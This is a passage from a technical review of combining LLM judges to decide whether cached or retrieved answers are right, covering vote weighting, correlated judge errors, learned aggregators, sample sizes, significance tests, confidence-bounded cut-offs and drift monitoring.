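All seven debates with the standard output limit were less accurate than their strongest member. When the copies of Qwen3-4B disagreed at the start, a judge with the right verdict abandoned it in 35% to 40% of cases. The mixed debates lost more accuracy because weaker models could persuade a stronger one. Laddha and colleagues did not run a simple majority vote among the same debaters, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the discussion and how much from including weaker judges.

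The debate in *RAL2M* failed differently, by rejecting almost everything. Ban and colleagues' debate, which began from opposite positions, sharply reduced wrong approvals. Laddha and colleagues' debaters had no assigned positions, so a confident mistake could spread because no debater was assigned to oppose it.

### Judges that check their own answers

In several of these studies, judges sometimes assessed their own answers. In Ullah and Serwadda's tests, codellama:34b had a J of about zero on its own queries, so it approved right and wrong ones at nearly the same rate. The strongest models did well on their own queries. Verga and colleagues found that, on one set of questions, the judge that most overrated a model's answers was the model itself. Pooling the verdicts reduced this bias. Across the models being judged, the differences between the panel's scores and the human scores had a standard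 deviation of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

A cache often holds replies from the same model that the operator would choose as a judge, and that model may approve its own mistakes for the same reasons it made them. The operator should measure the judge's false acceptance rate on its own replies, or use a different model to check them. A verified store has this problem only if a model drafted the answers.

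## Learning from labelled examples how to weigh the judges

A majority vote counts every yes equally, even though a yes from a judge that approves nearly everything is weak evidence that an answer is correct. With a sample of labelled answers, an operator can work out how much weight to give each judge's yes and no. More elaborate methods also learn which judges err together, or which judge to trust on which query, but they need more data, and it is harder to tell where their improvement comes from.

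### What a yes and a no are worth

If a share π of retrieved answers is right, the odds that an answer is right are π/(1 − π) before any judge votes. By Bayes' rule, a yes from a judge with recall r and false acceptance rate f multiplies the odds by r/f, and a no multiplies them by (1 − r)/(1 − f). If the judges err independently, the factors from all the judges multiply together. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, write the rule in logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

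log-odds = log(π/(1 − π)) + Σ log(r/f) + Σ log((1 − r)/(1 − f))

The first sum runs over the judges that approve and the second over those that reject. Take one strict judge and two lenient ones:

| Judge | Recall | False acceptance rate | A yes multiplies the odds by | A no multiplies the odds by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 0.42 |
| Lenient | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

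The strict judge's yes counts for far more than two lenient ones, which together multiply the odds by only 2.25. A lenient judge's no is more informative than its yes, because it rarely rejects a right answer. If 40% of retrieved answers are right, the votes give these probabilities:

| Strict judge | Lenient judges | Odds that the answer is right | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Both yes | 18 | 95% |
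| Yes | One yes, one no | 3 | 75% |
| No | Both yes | 0.63 | 39% |
| Yes | Both no | 0.5 | 33% |

A majority vote would serve the answer in the third row, which is more likely wrong than right. The log-odds rule serves an answer only when the odds that it is correct exceed the harm of a wrong approval divided by the harm of a wrong rejection. If the two errors are equally harmful, the strict judge and at least one lenient judge must approve. If a wrong approval is ten times as harmful, all three judges must approve. In that case, requiring all three causes about 310 units of harm per 1,000 queries, compared with 460 for the strict judge alone and about 2,340 for a majority vote.

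A judge that approves right and wrong answers at the same rate has no influence under this rule, because both its factors are 1. In *RAL2M*, Mistral approved about 99% of both right and wrong answers, so it would have had almost no influence.

Rates measured on a small sample can be misleading. If a judge approved none of 50 wrong answers, its measured false acceptance rate is zero and its approval gets infinite weight. Balasubramanian and colleagues allow a prior distribution on each rate, which works like adding a few imaginary verdicts. With one imaginary approval and one imaginary rejection, the estimate becomes 1 in 52, or about 2%.

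### Estimating the rates without labels

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. For yes-or-no verdicts it works as follows:

1. Take the majority verdict on each answer as a first guess at the truth.
2. Calculate each judge's recall and false acceptance rate as if that guess were correct.
3. Use those rates to work out the probability that each answer is right.
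4. Recalculate the rates, counting an answer with a probability of 0.8 as 80% right and 20% wrong.
5. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers settle.

The method gives more weight to judges that agree with the emerging consensus. This is reasonable if their errors are independent, because agreement would then be unlikely unless the judges were mostly right. If the judges share errors, they can also agree on wrong verdicts.

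As an extreme example, suppose three judges each have a recall of 90% and a false acceptance rate of 30%, but two are copies that always vote the same way. The copies decide every majority, so the method's first guess is their vote. The method then estimates that the copies never err, and stops. It estimates that the third judge, which is just as good, has a recall of 70% and a false acceptance rate of 35%. The copies still approve 30% of the wrong answers, and the third judge no longer affects the verdict.

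Labels correct the estimate of each judge's error rates, but not the double counting that comes from treating the judges as independent. With 40% of answers right, three approvals from these judges appear to give odds of 18 to 1 that an answer is right, but the true odds are 6 to 1. A service that required odds of 10 to 1 would serve the answer by mistake. Balasubramanian and colleagues constructed a more extreme case in which the independence formula, even with every judge's correct error rates, gives a probability of 97% when the true probability is 4%. Their example is artificial, since two of its three judges approve wrong answers more often than right ones.

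The method can also fail because it sorts items into fixed classes. *AGORA* (2026) shows that its model is wrong when judges rate a quality that varies continuously. A cache sometimes returns partly usable answers, which may cause similar problems.

### How much better weights help

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli tested three ways of weighting the nine judges. The first was Dawid and Skene's method. The second weighted each judge by its accuracy on labelled items, and the third gave less weight to judges whose errors were correlated. In RewardBench, the fourth dataset in the table, the task is to choose the better of two replies.

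| Accuracy | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by error correlations | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted with independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

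The first two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and independent voting. Correlation-based weights closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made the verdicts worse on AlphaNLI. On three of the four datasets, the best single judge beat every method.

Weighting by accuracy had little chance of helping because the judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64% to 72%. Any five judges therefore outweighed the other four, and the weights could do little except break ties. Ties occurred on 11 of the 1,000 items, and the improvement of 0.2 points amounts to two items.

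Kohli concludes that no weighting can overcome correlated votes, but this goes further than the tests. Balasubramanian and colleagues obtained larger gains with a model that has a term for every pair of judges:

log-odds = b + Σ aⱼsⱼ + Σ bⱼₖsⱼsₖ

Here sⱼ is 1 if judge j approves and 0 if it rejects, and bⱼₖ adjusts for judges j and k both approving. If the dependence between judges is the same on right and wrong answers, the pair terms cancel and a weighted vote with corrected weights is enough. For the two copies above, halving each copy's weight removes the double counting. If the dependence differs, as it did when Rao and Callison-Burch's judges shared more wrong approvals than wrong rejections, the pair terms remain.

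Six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, voted on three tasks. The closest to judging retrieved answers is the relevance task, which asked whether a passage contained the answer to a question.

| Accuracy | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Same dependence on both classes | 88% | 77% | 64% |
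| Different dependence on each class | 90% | 79% | 68% |

The models learned from up to 3,000 items per task without using labels. Correlated votes can contain information that a weighted vote does not use. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove this for an extreme case in which every judge approves half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so a single vote gives no information about whether an answer is right. In this case the judges tend to vote together only when the answer is right, so in a large panel a lopsided vote in either direction reveals a right answer. The effective number of judges does not capture this, because it describes only how much an average of the votes varies.

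Balasubramanian and colleagues report no accuracy for single judges, so these results do not show that the panel beat its best member. They also report no false acceptance rates. Kohli tested neither pair terms nor the related approach of *From Many Voices to One*, which models hidden factors that judges share. Kohli still expects the hidden-factor approach to have the same limit. Testing both on one set of retrieved answers, with the best judge included, would settle the disagreement.

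*Who can we trust?*, by Qian, Sun and colleagues, proposes another method that needs no labels, this one for judges that compare answers in pairs. It estimates each judge's reliability along with the ranking of the answers. It could suit a service that retrieves several candidates, but it does not determine whether the best of them is good enough to serve.

### A gate that weighs votes by query

Fixed weights cannot reflect that a judge may be reliable on insurance questions but poor on medical ones. Hong and colleagues therefore used about 57,600 labelled queries from the RAL2M dataset to train two aggregators that also receive the query's embedding.

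In the simpler one, a small neural network turns the embedding into five gates, one per judge, each between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each vote by its gate and combines the results into a probability that the answer is right:

p = σ(b + Σ wᵢgᵢsᵢ)

Here gᵢ is the gate for judge i, wᵢ is a learned weight that is the same for every query, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. A judge that rejects has sᵢ = 0, so its gate has no effect, and the query can influence the verdict only through judges that approve. If all five judges reject, the model gives the same probability for every query.

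That restriction is weaker than it looks. Mistral approved almost everything, so its gate was nearly always active, and the network could use it to raise or lower the probability based on the query alone.

### The latent model, step by step

The second aggregator gives each judge a hidden number, zᵢ, meant to represent its competence on the current query. The model assigns an "energy" to every combination of hidden numbers and verdict, and combinations with lower energy are more probable. The energy is the sum of three parts. A context part depends on the query, a compatibility part links each hidden number to that judge's vote, and an interaction part links all the hidden numbers to the verdict. For a new query, the calculation has five steps:

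1. Two networks read the query's embedding and produce an expected competence μᵢ and an uncertainty σᵢ for each judge. A third produces a gate gᵢ.
2. The model adjusts each competence to take account of the judge's vote and the verdict that the panel currently favours:

   new zᵢ = (μᵢ/σᵢ² + θᵢ + Wᵢsᵢ + gᵢt) / (1/σᵢ² + 1)

The model learns θᵢ and Wᵢ, and t is the pull of the current verdict. The model blends the new value with the old one to avoid large swings, and repeats the update 60 times. It then draws 1,024 random sets of competences around the final values to allow for uncertainty. Another network turns each gated set into a probability that the answer is right. The model averages these probabilities and approves the answer if the result is above 0.5.

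The table compares both aggregators with the plain majority vote, after random vetoes reduce the majority vote's recall to match theirs. Recall is again calculated from precision and F1.

| Aggregator | Accuracy | Recall (derived) | False acceptance rate | Majority vote at equal recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural gate | 64.2% | 60% | 32.5% | 40% |
| Latent model | 70.7% | 56% | 13.9% | 38% |

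The latent model's recall may be lower than 56%. If 43% of the retrieved answers were right, as the other results imply, its accuracy and false acceptance rate give a recall of about 50%. At that recall, the majority vote would approve 34% of the wrong answers, still far more than the latent model does.

The latent model also beats the best single judge, Qwen, which had an estimated recall of 40% and false acceptance rate of 18%. If enough of the latent model's approvals were vetoed at random to lower its recall to 40%, it would approve 10% or 11% of the wrong answers. The neural gate, with its recall lowered in the same way, would approve 22%, so a service that needed few wrong approvals would have done better with Qwen than with the gate. Even the latent model was wrong in 27% of its approvals. On this benchmark, serving the answers it approves does less harm than always using the fallback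 only if a wrong approval is less than 2.7 times as harmful as a wrong rejection.

The latent model also needs a great deal of labelled data:

| Share of the training data | False acceptance rate | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (5,756 queries) | 47.8% | 56.5% |
| 30% | 40.3% | 59.5% |
| 50% | 27.2% | 67.6% |
| 70% | 22.2% | 68.8% |
| 90% | 21.4% | 69.1% |
| All | 13.9% | 70.7% |

With 5,756 labelled queries, the learned weighting was less accurate than the majority vote and approved nearly as many wrong answers. Hong and colleagues expect a service in a single field to need far fewer labels than their mixed benchmark, but did not test this.

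Adding the last tenth of the training data appears to cut the false acceptance rate by a third, though adding the previous fifth had barely changed it. Accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, which implies that recall fell by about six points. Part of the final drop in false acceptances therefore came from the model becoming stricter, rather than better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Does the latent model need the votes?

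Hong and colleagues attribute the improvement to modelling each judge's competence and the dependence between judges. But the latent model could also produce a verdict from the query alone, because the competences and gates are computed from the embedding. If training set every Wᵢ to zero, the votes would have no effect, and the model would still classify queries.

Such a classifier might do well on this benchmark. An LLM wrote the mismatched queries, and some look like mismatches even without the stored answer. A query about "this English chef" that never names the chef, or about "the Act" without naming a country, is probably a mismatch whatever the retriever returns. The benchmark also has about eight queries per stored question, and Hong and colleagues do not say whether they kept queries about the same question together when they split the data. If they did not, the model could have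 learned from a training query about the first synthetic material that a reworded version in the test set was also a mismatch.

Their worked example does not support their argument. Three judges vote yes, yes and no on a mismatched pair, and the model's output correctly matches the third vote. The model multiplies the competences (0.2, 0.3 and 0.9) by the gates (0.3, 0.4 and 0.9) to get a consensus score of about 0.9 and a 15% probability that the answer is right. Both sets of numbers come from the query, and the example skips the step that would bring in the votes, so reversing all three votes would give the same result.

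Two findings suggest that the model does more than recognise synthetic queries. Its accuracy rose from 65.8% with two judges to 70.9% with five, so the extra votes probably helped, although each judge also gives the model another hidden number. In the Chinese financial test, the model learned from 10,000 synthetic queries but was tested on 2,000 realistic ones, where quirks of the synthetic queries should not help much. It reached 95% accuracy, compared with 80% for the majority vote.

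The Chinese result still leaves open whether the votes were necessary. A model that learns which topics the store covers could reject many unanswerable queries without using the votes. That would help customers, but the service wouldn't need to pay for five judges to do it.

Hong and colleagues report no baseline that sees only the query, although one would take little compute to train on the same embeddings. A baseline that sees only the votes would be just as simple. Five yes-or-no votes can form only 32 patterns, so an operator can count how often each pattern goes with a right answer and approve answers whose patterns are reliable enough. The case for combining votes with the query would be much stronger if the latent model clearly beat both baselines on stored questions absent from its training data. Without that comparison, the model's 13.9% is poor evidence that a panel reduces wrong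 approvals.

### Correcting the approval rate instead of the verdicts

In their study of feedback on student programs, Jain and colleagues instead used labels to help estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The share a judge approves does not give that figure directly, because it also reflects the judge's errors.

Fourteen judges assessed feedback from 14 models, which gave 196 approval shares. A regression was used to estimate the 42 numbers that best explained these shares: the share of each model's feedback that was valid, each judge's recall, and the rate at which each judge rejected invalid feedback. The approval shares alone cannot determine these numbers. A judge that approves 78% of answers with a recall of 0.90 might have a false acceptance rate of 0.30 if 80% of the answers are right, or 0.60 if 60% are right. The regression therefore also penalised estimates that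 differed from the values known from labelled feedback, with the heaviest penalty on errors in how often judges reject invalid feedback.

Without any labelled sets, the largest error in the estimated share was 15.8 percentage points. One labelled set, about 1,000 items on average, reduced it to roughly the level of the best veto rule, whose largest error was 2.8 points. With five labelled sets the error was 1.2 points, but comparing this with the veto rule's 2.8 favours the regression. Only one of the six labelled sets then remained for testing, so the 1.2 is an average of six single errors, while the 2.8 is the largest of six.

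The regression corrects only the estimate of the overall share of right answers, so it cannot stop a wrong answer from reaching a customer. A service could still use it to monitor that share after a change to the retriever or the store, but it assumes that each judge's error rates stay the same whatever produced the answers. If a new retriever returns wrong answers that are harder to spot, the judges will approve more of them, and some of those approvals will look like an improvement in the retriever.

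### Protecting the panel from a broken judge

RoPoLL, a method Acharya and colleagues presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, combines judges' scores without labels. It is meant for judges that occasionally fail completely, for example by returning unreadable output that the software records as zeros. It applies to panels that score an answer on several qualities, and it replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores.

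Suppose three judges score an answer for accuracy and completeness. One gives it 4 and 4, another gives it 4 and 3, and a broken judge gives it 0 and 0. The average is about 2.7 and 2.3, which matches none of the judges' scores. The geometric median is exactly 4 and 3, and would stay there even if the broken judge's scores were ten times as far from that point in the same direction.

In one test, Acharya and colleagues replaced 30% of the scores from three small judges with random extremes. Combining the scores by geometric median gave a typical error of 1.18, compared with about 1.45 for the average. Without the random scores, the geometric median was 0.9% worse than the average in the median case and 6.4% worse at most. Failures were much rarer in practice than in the test. The judges' unreadable output averaged 0.6% on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, though it reached 33% for the smallest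 judge.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the geometric median is the same as the majority verdict. If yes is 1 and no is 0, the total distance from 1 is the number of rejections and the total distance from 0 is the number of approvals, so the total is smallest at the verdict most judges gave. The method could help a panel whose members grade exactness, coverage and other criteria separately. But it protects only against failures in a minority of judges, so a hard negative that most of the panel approves is still accepted.

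## Testing a panel and choosing how to use it

Panels beat a single judge in some of these experiments but did no better, or did worse, in others. An operator therefore has to test a panel on the service's own queries and answers to find out whether it is worth the extra calls.

### Building the test sample

The operator should randomly sample real queries from the logs and pair each with the retriever's top-ranked answer. The sample has to include answers that the current system rejected, because the served answers contain only the wrong answers that the system already misses. People then label each pair without seeing the judges' verdicts.

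An LLM is a poor substitute for human reviewers. When Xin and Abouelseoud checked 150 borderline matches, an LLM gave the same label as a human reviewer on only 53% of them, or 71% when the labels were reduced to yes and no. Two people can agree much more closely. Two reviewers working with Cui and colleagues labeled 49 reused answers to web searches with a κ of 0.957, although a cautious cache had already approved these matches and many were probably easy.

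A random sample may contain few hard negatives, so it helps to add some. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe how Netflix did this for the judges that check its short explanations of why it recommends a title. The test set had about 900 human-labelled explanations, combining real output, examples that expert writers made to fail in known ways, and borderline cases that an LLM wrote. About 54% were failures, far more than in real output, so Kong and colleagues warn against treating results on this set as error rates for live traffic.

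For stored answers, the second-closest entry to each query can serve as a hard negative once a person has confirmed that it does not fit. Changing one condition in a real query, much as Hong and colleagues did, can also produce hard negatives. The operator should report the false acceptance rate on these added pairs separately from the rate on the random sample.

Next, the operator divides the sample by date and uses the older part to choose the panel's members, prompts, voting rule and cut-offs. The operator also uses this part to pick the best single judge and make a version of it strict enough that its recall matches the panel's. The newer part is for one final test of the panel, the best single judge and its stricter version. The test should also include a plain similarity threshold, because one beat both the judge and the panel in Hong and colleagues' Chinese test.

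Xin and Abouelseoud's results show how skipping these precautions can make a model look better than it is. On web searches, one of their checking models seemed to let the cache serve 4.5 points more requests at the same error rate when they picked the best cut-off after seeing the results. When they chose the cut-off on earlier traffic and tested it on later traffic, the best gain was 2.3 points. In another comparison, a model appeared to beat the similarity threshold at all six settings when they measured the two on different sets of requests. On the same requests, the model did worse at five settings and tied at one.

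### How many wrong answers the test needs

A judge with a false acceptance rate of f rejects all of n wrong answers with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with seeing no wrong approvals:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a judge approves none of 50 wrong answers, its true error rate on such answers could still be almost 6%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 wrong answers with no approvals, and more if the judge approves any.

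| Wrong approvals found | Wrong answers needed to show a rate below 5% | Wrong answers needed to show a rate below 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

The calculation assumes that the wrong answers are independent, so ten rewordings of one question do not count as ten.

### Comparing the panel with one judge

Suppose the test part contains 400 wrong answers. The single judge approves 60 of them, a false acceptance rate of 15%, and the panel approves 44, a rate of 11%. Whether the difference could be luck depends on how often the two disagreed.

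| | Panel approves | Panel rejects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single judge approves | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Single judge rejects | 8 | 332 | 340 |
| Total | 44 | 356 | 400 |

McNemar's test uses only the 32 answers on which the verdicts differ. If the panel and the judge were equally good at rejecting wrong answers, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 is

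p = 2 · Σ C(32, i) / 2³², for i from 0 to 8

which is about 0.007, so luck is an unlikely explanation. A 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 1.3 to 6.7 points. A test that treated the two sets of verdicts as separate samples would give a p of about 0.09, because it ignores that both faced the same answers. Sample size matters as well. With 200 wrong answers and the same proportions, the split would be 12 to 4 and p about 0.08.

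Only disagreements affect the comparison between a panel and a single judge, so people can compare them by labelling just the answers on which they differ. If they differed on 32 wrong answers and 100 right ones in a sample of 2,000 pairs, 132 labels would be enough. The 100 right answers show whether the two have equal recall. If the panel rejected 80 of them and the single judge only 20, the panel may simply be stricter. Measuring either false acceptance rate still requires labels on the answers where the two agree.

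An operator who tries several panels on the test part and reports the best one has to correct for the number tried. The simplest correction is to multiply p by that number, so with ten panels, a p of 0.007 becomes 0.07.

### Cut-offs with a guarantee

If a judge returns a probability along with its verdict, the service can act only on confident verdicts. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, choose the cut-off in a way that limits the error rate. Their judges decide whether an answer to a factual question is correct, without a reference answer. A judge that gives "true" a probability of p has an uncertainty of

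−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is highest when p is 0.5. The method then works as follows:

1. Run the judge on labelled examples and record each verdict's uncertainty and whether the verdict was wrong.
2. For each possible cut-off, count the m verdicts with uncertainty at or below it and the w errors among them.
3. Calculate the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate, which at 95% confidence is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters w + 1 and m − w. With no errors, this is the 3/n rule again.
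4. Use the loosest cut-off whose bound stays within the chosen limit.

When a verdict is too uncertain, the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. The second verdict has its own cut-off, and if it is also too uncertain, the judge abstains.

Badshah and colleagues tested four judges of up to 14 billion parameters on two models' answers to 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. The average error rate among the verdicts the system kept stayed within the limit in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset. The table shows the share of verdicts kept under a 20% limit when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers.

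| Method | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 59% | 5% |
| Second attempt, judge reviews its own verdict | 60% | 7% |
| Second attempt, web-search prompt with no results in it | 83% | 57% |
| Second attempt, web-search prompt with results | 100% | 74% |

On both datasets, more than half of the improvement appeared with the new prompt alone, although Badshah and colleagues attribute the improvement to the evidence. An operator could therefore try a second prompt before paying for searches.

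A 20% error rate is far too high for a bank, but with a limit of 5%, no judge kept more than 21% of its verdicts, and most kept 2% or less.

The guarantee also limits the share of kept verdicts that are wrong, rather than the false acceptance rate, which is what matters here. Badshah and colleagues call this share the false discovery rate, but it includes wrong rejections as well as wrong approvals. If 95% of the answers behind those verdicts are right, a judge that approves everything meets a 5% limit but has a false acceptance rate of 100%. To limit false acceptance, the operator can apply the same calculation to wrong answers only, with n as the number of labelled wrong answers and w as the number approved. For the panel that approved 44 of 400, the upper bound is about 14%.

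The guarantee strictly holds only for cut-offs fixed in advance, so choosing the best of many weakens it. Badshah and colleagues also tested a version that corrects for this search, which reduced the share of verdicts kept from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA and from 82% to 5% on another dataset. They consider the correction much too cautious because neighbouring cut-offs keep almost the same verdicts. Testing the chosen cut-off once on fresh labelled answers makes the correction unnecessary.

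### Calling judges only where they can help

A service can judge only some of the retrieved answers. Xin and Abouelseoud's cache serves matches with a similarity of at least 0.97 directly, rejects those below 0.80 and checks the rest. About 27% of chat prompts and 57% of web searches fell in between. At those rates, a three-judge panel would average 0.8 calls per chat prompt and 1.7 per web search instead of 3. Calling the third judge only when the first two disagree would reduce the number of calls further.

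The operator has to set the limits using labelled answers. If nobody will check matches above 0.97, the operator needs about 300 labelled matches from that range, all of them right, to show that fewer than 1% are wrong. In *RAL2M*, a similarity threshold barely separated right answers from hard negatives, so a store like the one in that paper may have no range that is safe to leave unchecked.

Incorrect labels can lead to the wrong choice of limit. In Xin and Abouelseoud's chat data, raising the upper limit from 0.97 to 0.99 seemed to increase the best gain from checking to 5.2 points. But a human review found that roughly four in five of the high-similarity matches labelled wrong were usable, so the labels had counted the checking model's rejections of good answers as correct. After Xin and Abouelseoud corrected for this, the higher limit led to a loss of 1.2 points, and they withdrew the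 earlier finding.

The operator can also decide answer by answer whether to ask another judge. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a cascade in which a cheap model handles the items it is confident about and passes the rest to a stronger judge. Rao and Callison-Burch tested cascades that began with the same cheap model, Jev. On seven of nine datasets, a cascade matched the best LLM judge for less than half its cost, and on one of those seven it did so for 5.6% of the cost. On a dataset of student essays, however, the best cascade passed 98.5% of the items to the stronger judge, so it saved almost nothing.

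A cascade cannot correct an error that both judges make, or one that the first judge makes confidently. Setting its cut-off also takes more labels than an operator might expect. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, the uncertainty with about 100 labels was so large that the paper's rule accepted a cut-off only if the cascade lost almost no items to the stronger judge.

If the operator can put a price on each kind of error, the cut-off follows from those prices. Suppose a wrong approval does ten units of harm, a wrong rejection does one, and a judge call costs 0.05. A second judge would reject half of the first judge's wrong approvals and a fifth of its right ones. If the first judge's approval is wrong with probability q, a second call is worthwhile when

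q · 0.5 · 10 > (1 − q) · 0.2 · 1 + 0.05

which means when q is above about 4.8%. If the call were free, the limit would still be 3.8%, so most of the cost of this second judge comes from the good answers it rejects. The service needs a second opinion only on approvals, because a rejected answer already leads to the fallback.

### What checking adds to a cache

In a study revised in November 2026, Xin and Abouelseoud measure how much a cache gains from checking borderline matches. They replay about 210,000 chat prompts and web searches, and 60,000 Quora questions. The checker is a cross-encoder, a small model that reads the query and the stored answer together and returns a score. Xin sells a verification service based on these methods, though the results are not especially favorable to it.

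The table shows how many percentage points more requests the cache served than one using only a similarity threshold, at the same error rate.

| Checker | Chat prompts | Web searches | Quora questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect (largest gain) | +20.6 | +27.9 | +11.3 |
| Off-the-shelf model (range over six settings) | +0.9 to +3.1 | −1.7 to 0.0 | −0.5 to 0.0 |
| Fine-tuned model (best of six settings) | +6.9 | +2.3 | +0.9 |

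The perfect checker used the benchmark's own labels, so its gain is the upper limit for any judge or panel in this design. The off-the-shelf model gained little on chat prompts and slightly hurt results elsewhere. On web searches, it was worse than the similarity score at ranking the borderline matches. Two larger off-the-shelf models were hardly better.

Fine-tuning trains the model further on labelled examples, here borderline matches from the same traffic. The fine-tuned model beat the threshold at all 18 settings. On chat prompts, it scored a random right match above a random wrong one 88% of the time, compared with 72% before training. An operator who has labelled thousands of answers for a learned aggregator could use them to train one small checker instead. The checker would also be faster, since the model took about 33 milliseconds per check, or 9 to 19 milliseconds averaged over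 all requests. The study did not test LLM judges or panels, so it cannot show which would do better.

Xin and Abouelseoud also tried two ways of answering a request after its closest entry was rejected. Checking the second-closest entry raised the share of chat prompts served by about 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points, with no clear rise in errors. On web searches, it served more requests but often gave more wrong answers. The second method, having an LLM rewrite the rejected answer, worked badly. The same LLM compared its rewrites with a reference answer and judged 22% to 61% of them wrong, although it may have been too strict about small differences.

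Training needs enough fairly accurate labels. On web searches, fine-tuning on 500 examples or fewer made the model slightly worse, and it began to help at 1,000. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the training labels reduced the benefit, and flipping 40% made the model worse than the untrained one on all three datasets. Real labelling mistakes are often systematic, for instance if users rarely complain about plausible wrong answers, so a service may tolerate fewer of them than it would random ones.

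On older customer-support messages from Twitter, fine-tuning helped with messages to Amazon, but with messages to Comcast it lowered the model's rate of ranking right matches above wrong ones from 86% to 68%. Xin and Abouelseoud attribute the drop to a fivefold rise in the share of right matches among Comcast messages between the training and test periods. But this measure does not depend on how common right matches are, so the matches themselves must also have changed, perhaps because, as they suggest, the company's replies became more standardised. The training data also contained only about 26 right matches, too few to teach the model much.

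A simple statistical check on the share of correct matches flagged the Comcast traffic partway through the test period but never flagged the Amazon traffic. Xin and Abouelseoud ran the check only on past data from these two companies.

### Signs that the panel has stopped working

*PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to mean that an unchanged judge agrees less with people because the cases it evaluates have changed. A provider can also replace the model behind a judge without notice. If the share of approved answers changes, the operator has to find out which of the two happened.

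*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates a change in the judge from other changes by using an anchor set, a fixed set of items that people labelled before monitoring began. The current judge rescores items from this set at regular intervals. Because the items and their labels stay the same, only a change in the judge can shift the results. Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the method detected the change in all 60 runs. An anchor set cannot show whether new queries have become harder, so the service also needs fresh labels.

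Repeating a standard test for change after every new result causes false alarms. In Li's experiment, doing this at the 5% level raised an alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Li instead uses a test that works like a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, a stake of 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever growing to 20, however often the operator checks. A small service could more simply test once a month and divide the 5% level by the number of tests it plans.

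To get fresh labels, Kong and colleagues had people rate about 300 new explanations a week, and retuned the judges when agreement fell too far. A weekly sample of that size reveals only large changes. If 15 of 300 approved answers are wrong, the measured share is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 8%.

A cut-off that nobody rechecks can fail badly. Cui and colleagues set a similarity threshold on the first 10% of a stream of prompts whose topics then changed. It was meant to keep wrong answers below 1% of queries and let through 11 to 12.5 times that many. Their own cache avoids this with random audits. It sends a share φ of the queries it would have answered to the LLM instead, and checks whether the stored answer would have been right. If A of these audits find a wrong answer, the cache has served about

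A(1 − φ)/φ

wrong answers to other users. With φ at 20%, five failed audits imply about 20 wrong answers served. Because the cache picks the audits at random, the estimate is right on average even if the traffic changes. The cache accepts fewer matches whenever its estimated errors run ahead of the budget, and it stayed within budget in all 15 tests. Most of those tests used benchmark labels, whereas a live service would need people or a reliable judge to check the audited answers. With a verified store, reviewers can simply check a random share of the answers already served.

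The share of requests a cache serves is a poor measure of answer quality. In *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?*, Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu (2026) ran caches with a loose matching threshold that served 51% to 60% of requests on two datasets, but an LLM judge considered only 2% to 4% of a sample of those matches reusable. When they switched to another embedding model and kept the old threshold, the cache served every request. A sudden rise in the share served can therefore indicate a problem, just as a sudden drop can.

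| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A judge's verdicts change on the anchor set | The provider changed the model, or someone changed the prompt | Measure the judge's recall and false acceptance rate again |
| The live approval share moves, but verdicts on the anchor set do not | The queries, the store or the retriever changed | Label a fresh sample and retune the cut-offs |
| Nearly every query finds a match above the threshold | A new embedding model is running with the old threshold | Set the threshold again from labelled answers |
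| One judge approves almost everything or returns unreadable output | The judge is faulty or misreads its prompt | Replace it or rewrite its prompt, then retest the panel |
| Reviewers find more wrong answers that every judge approved | The judges share a new kind of mistake | Add evidence or a different judge, since no voting rule can reject these answers |
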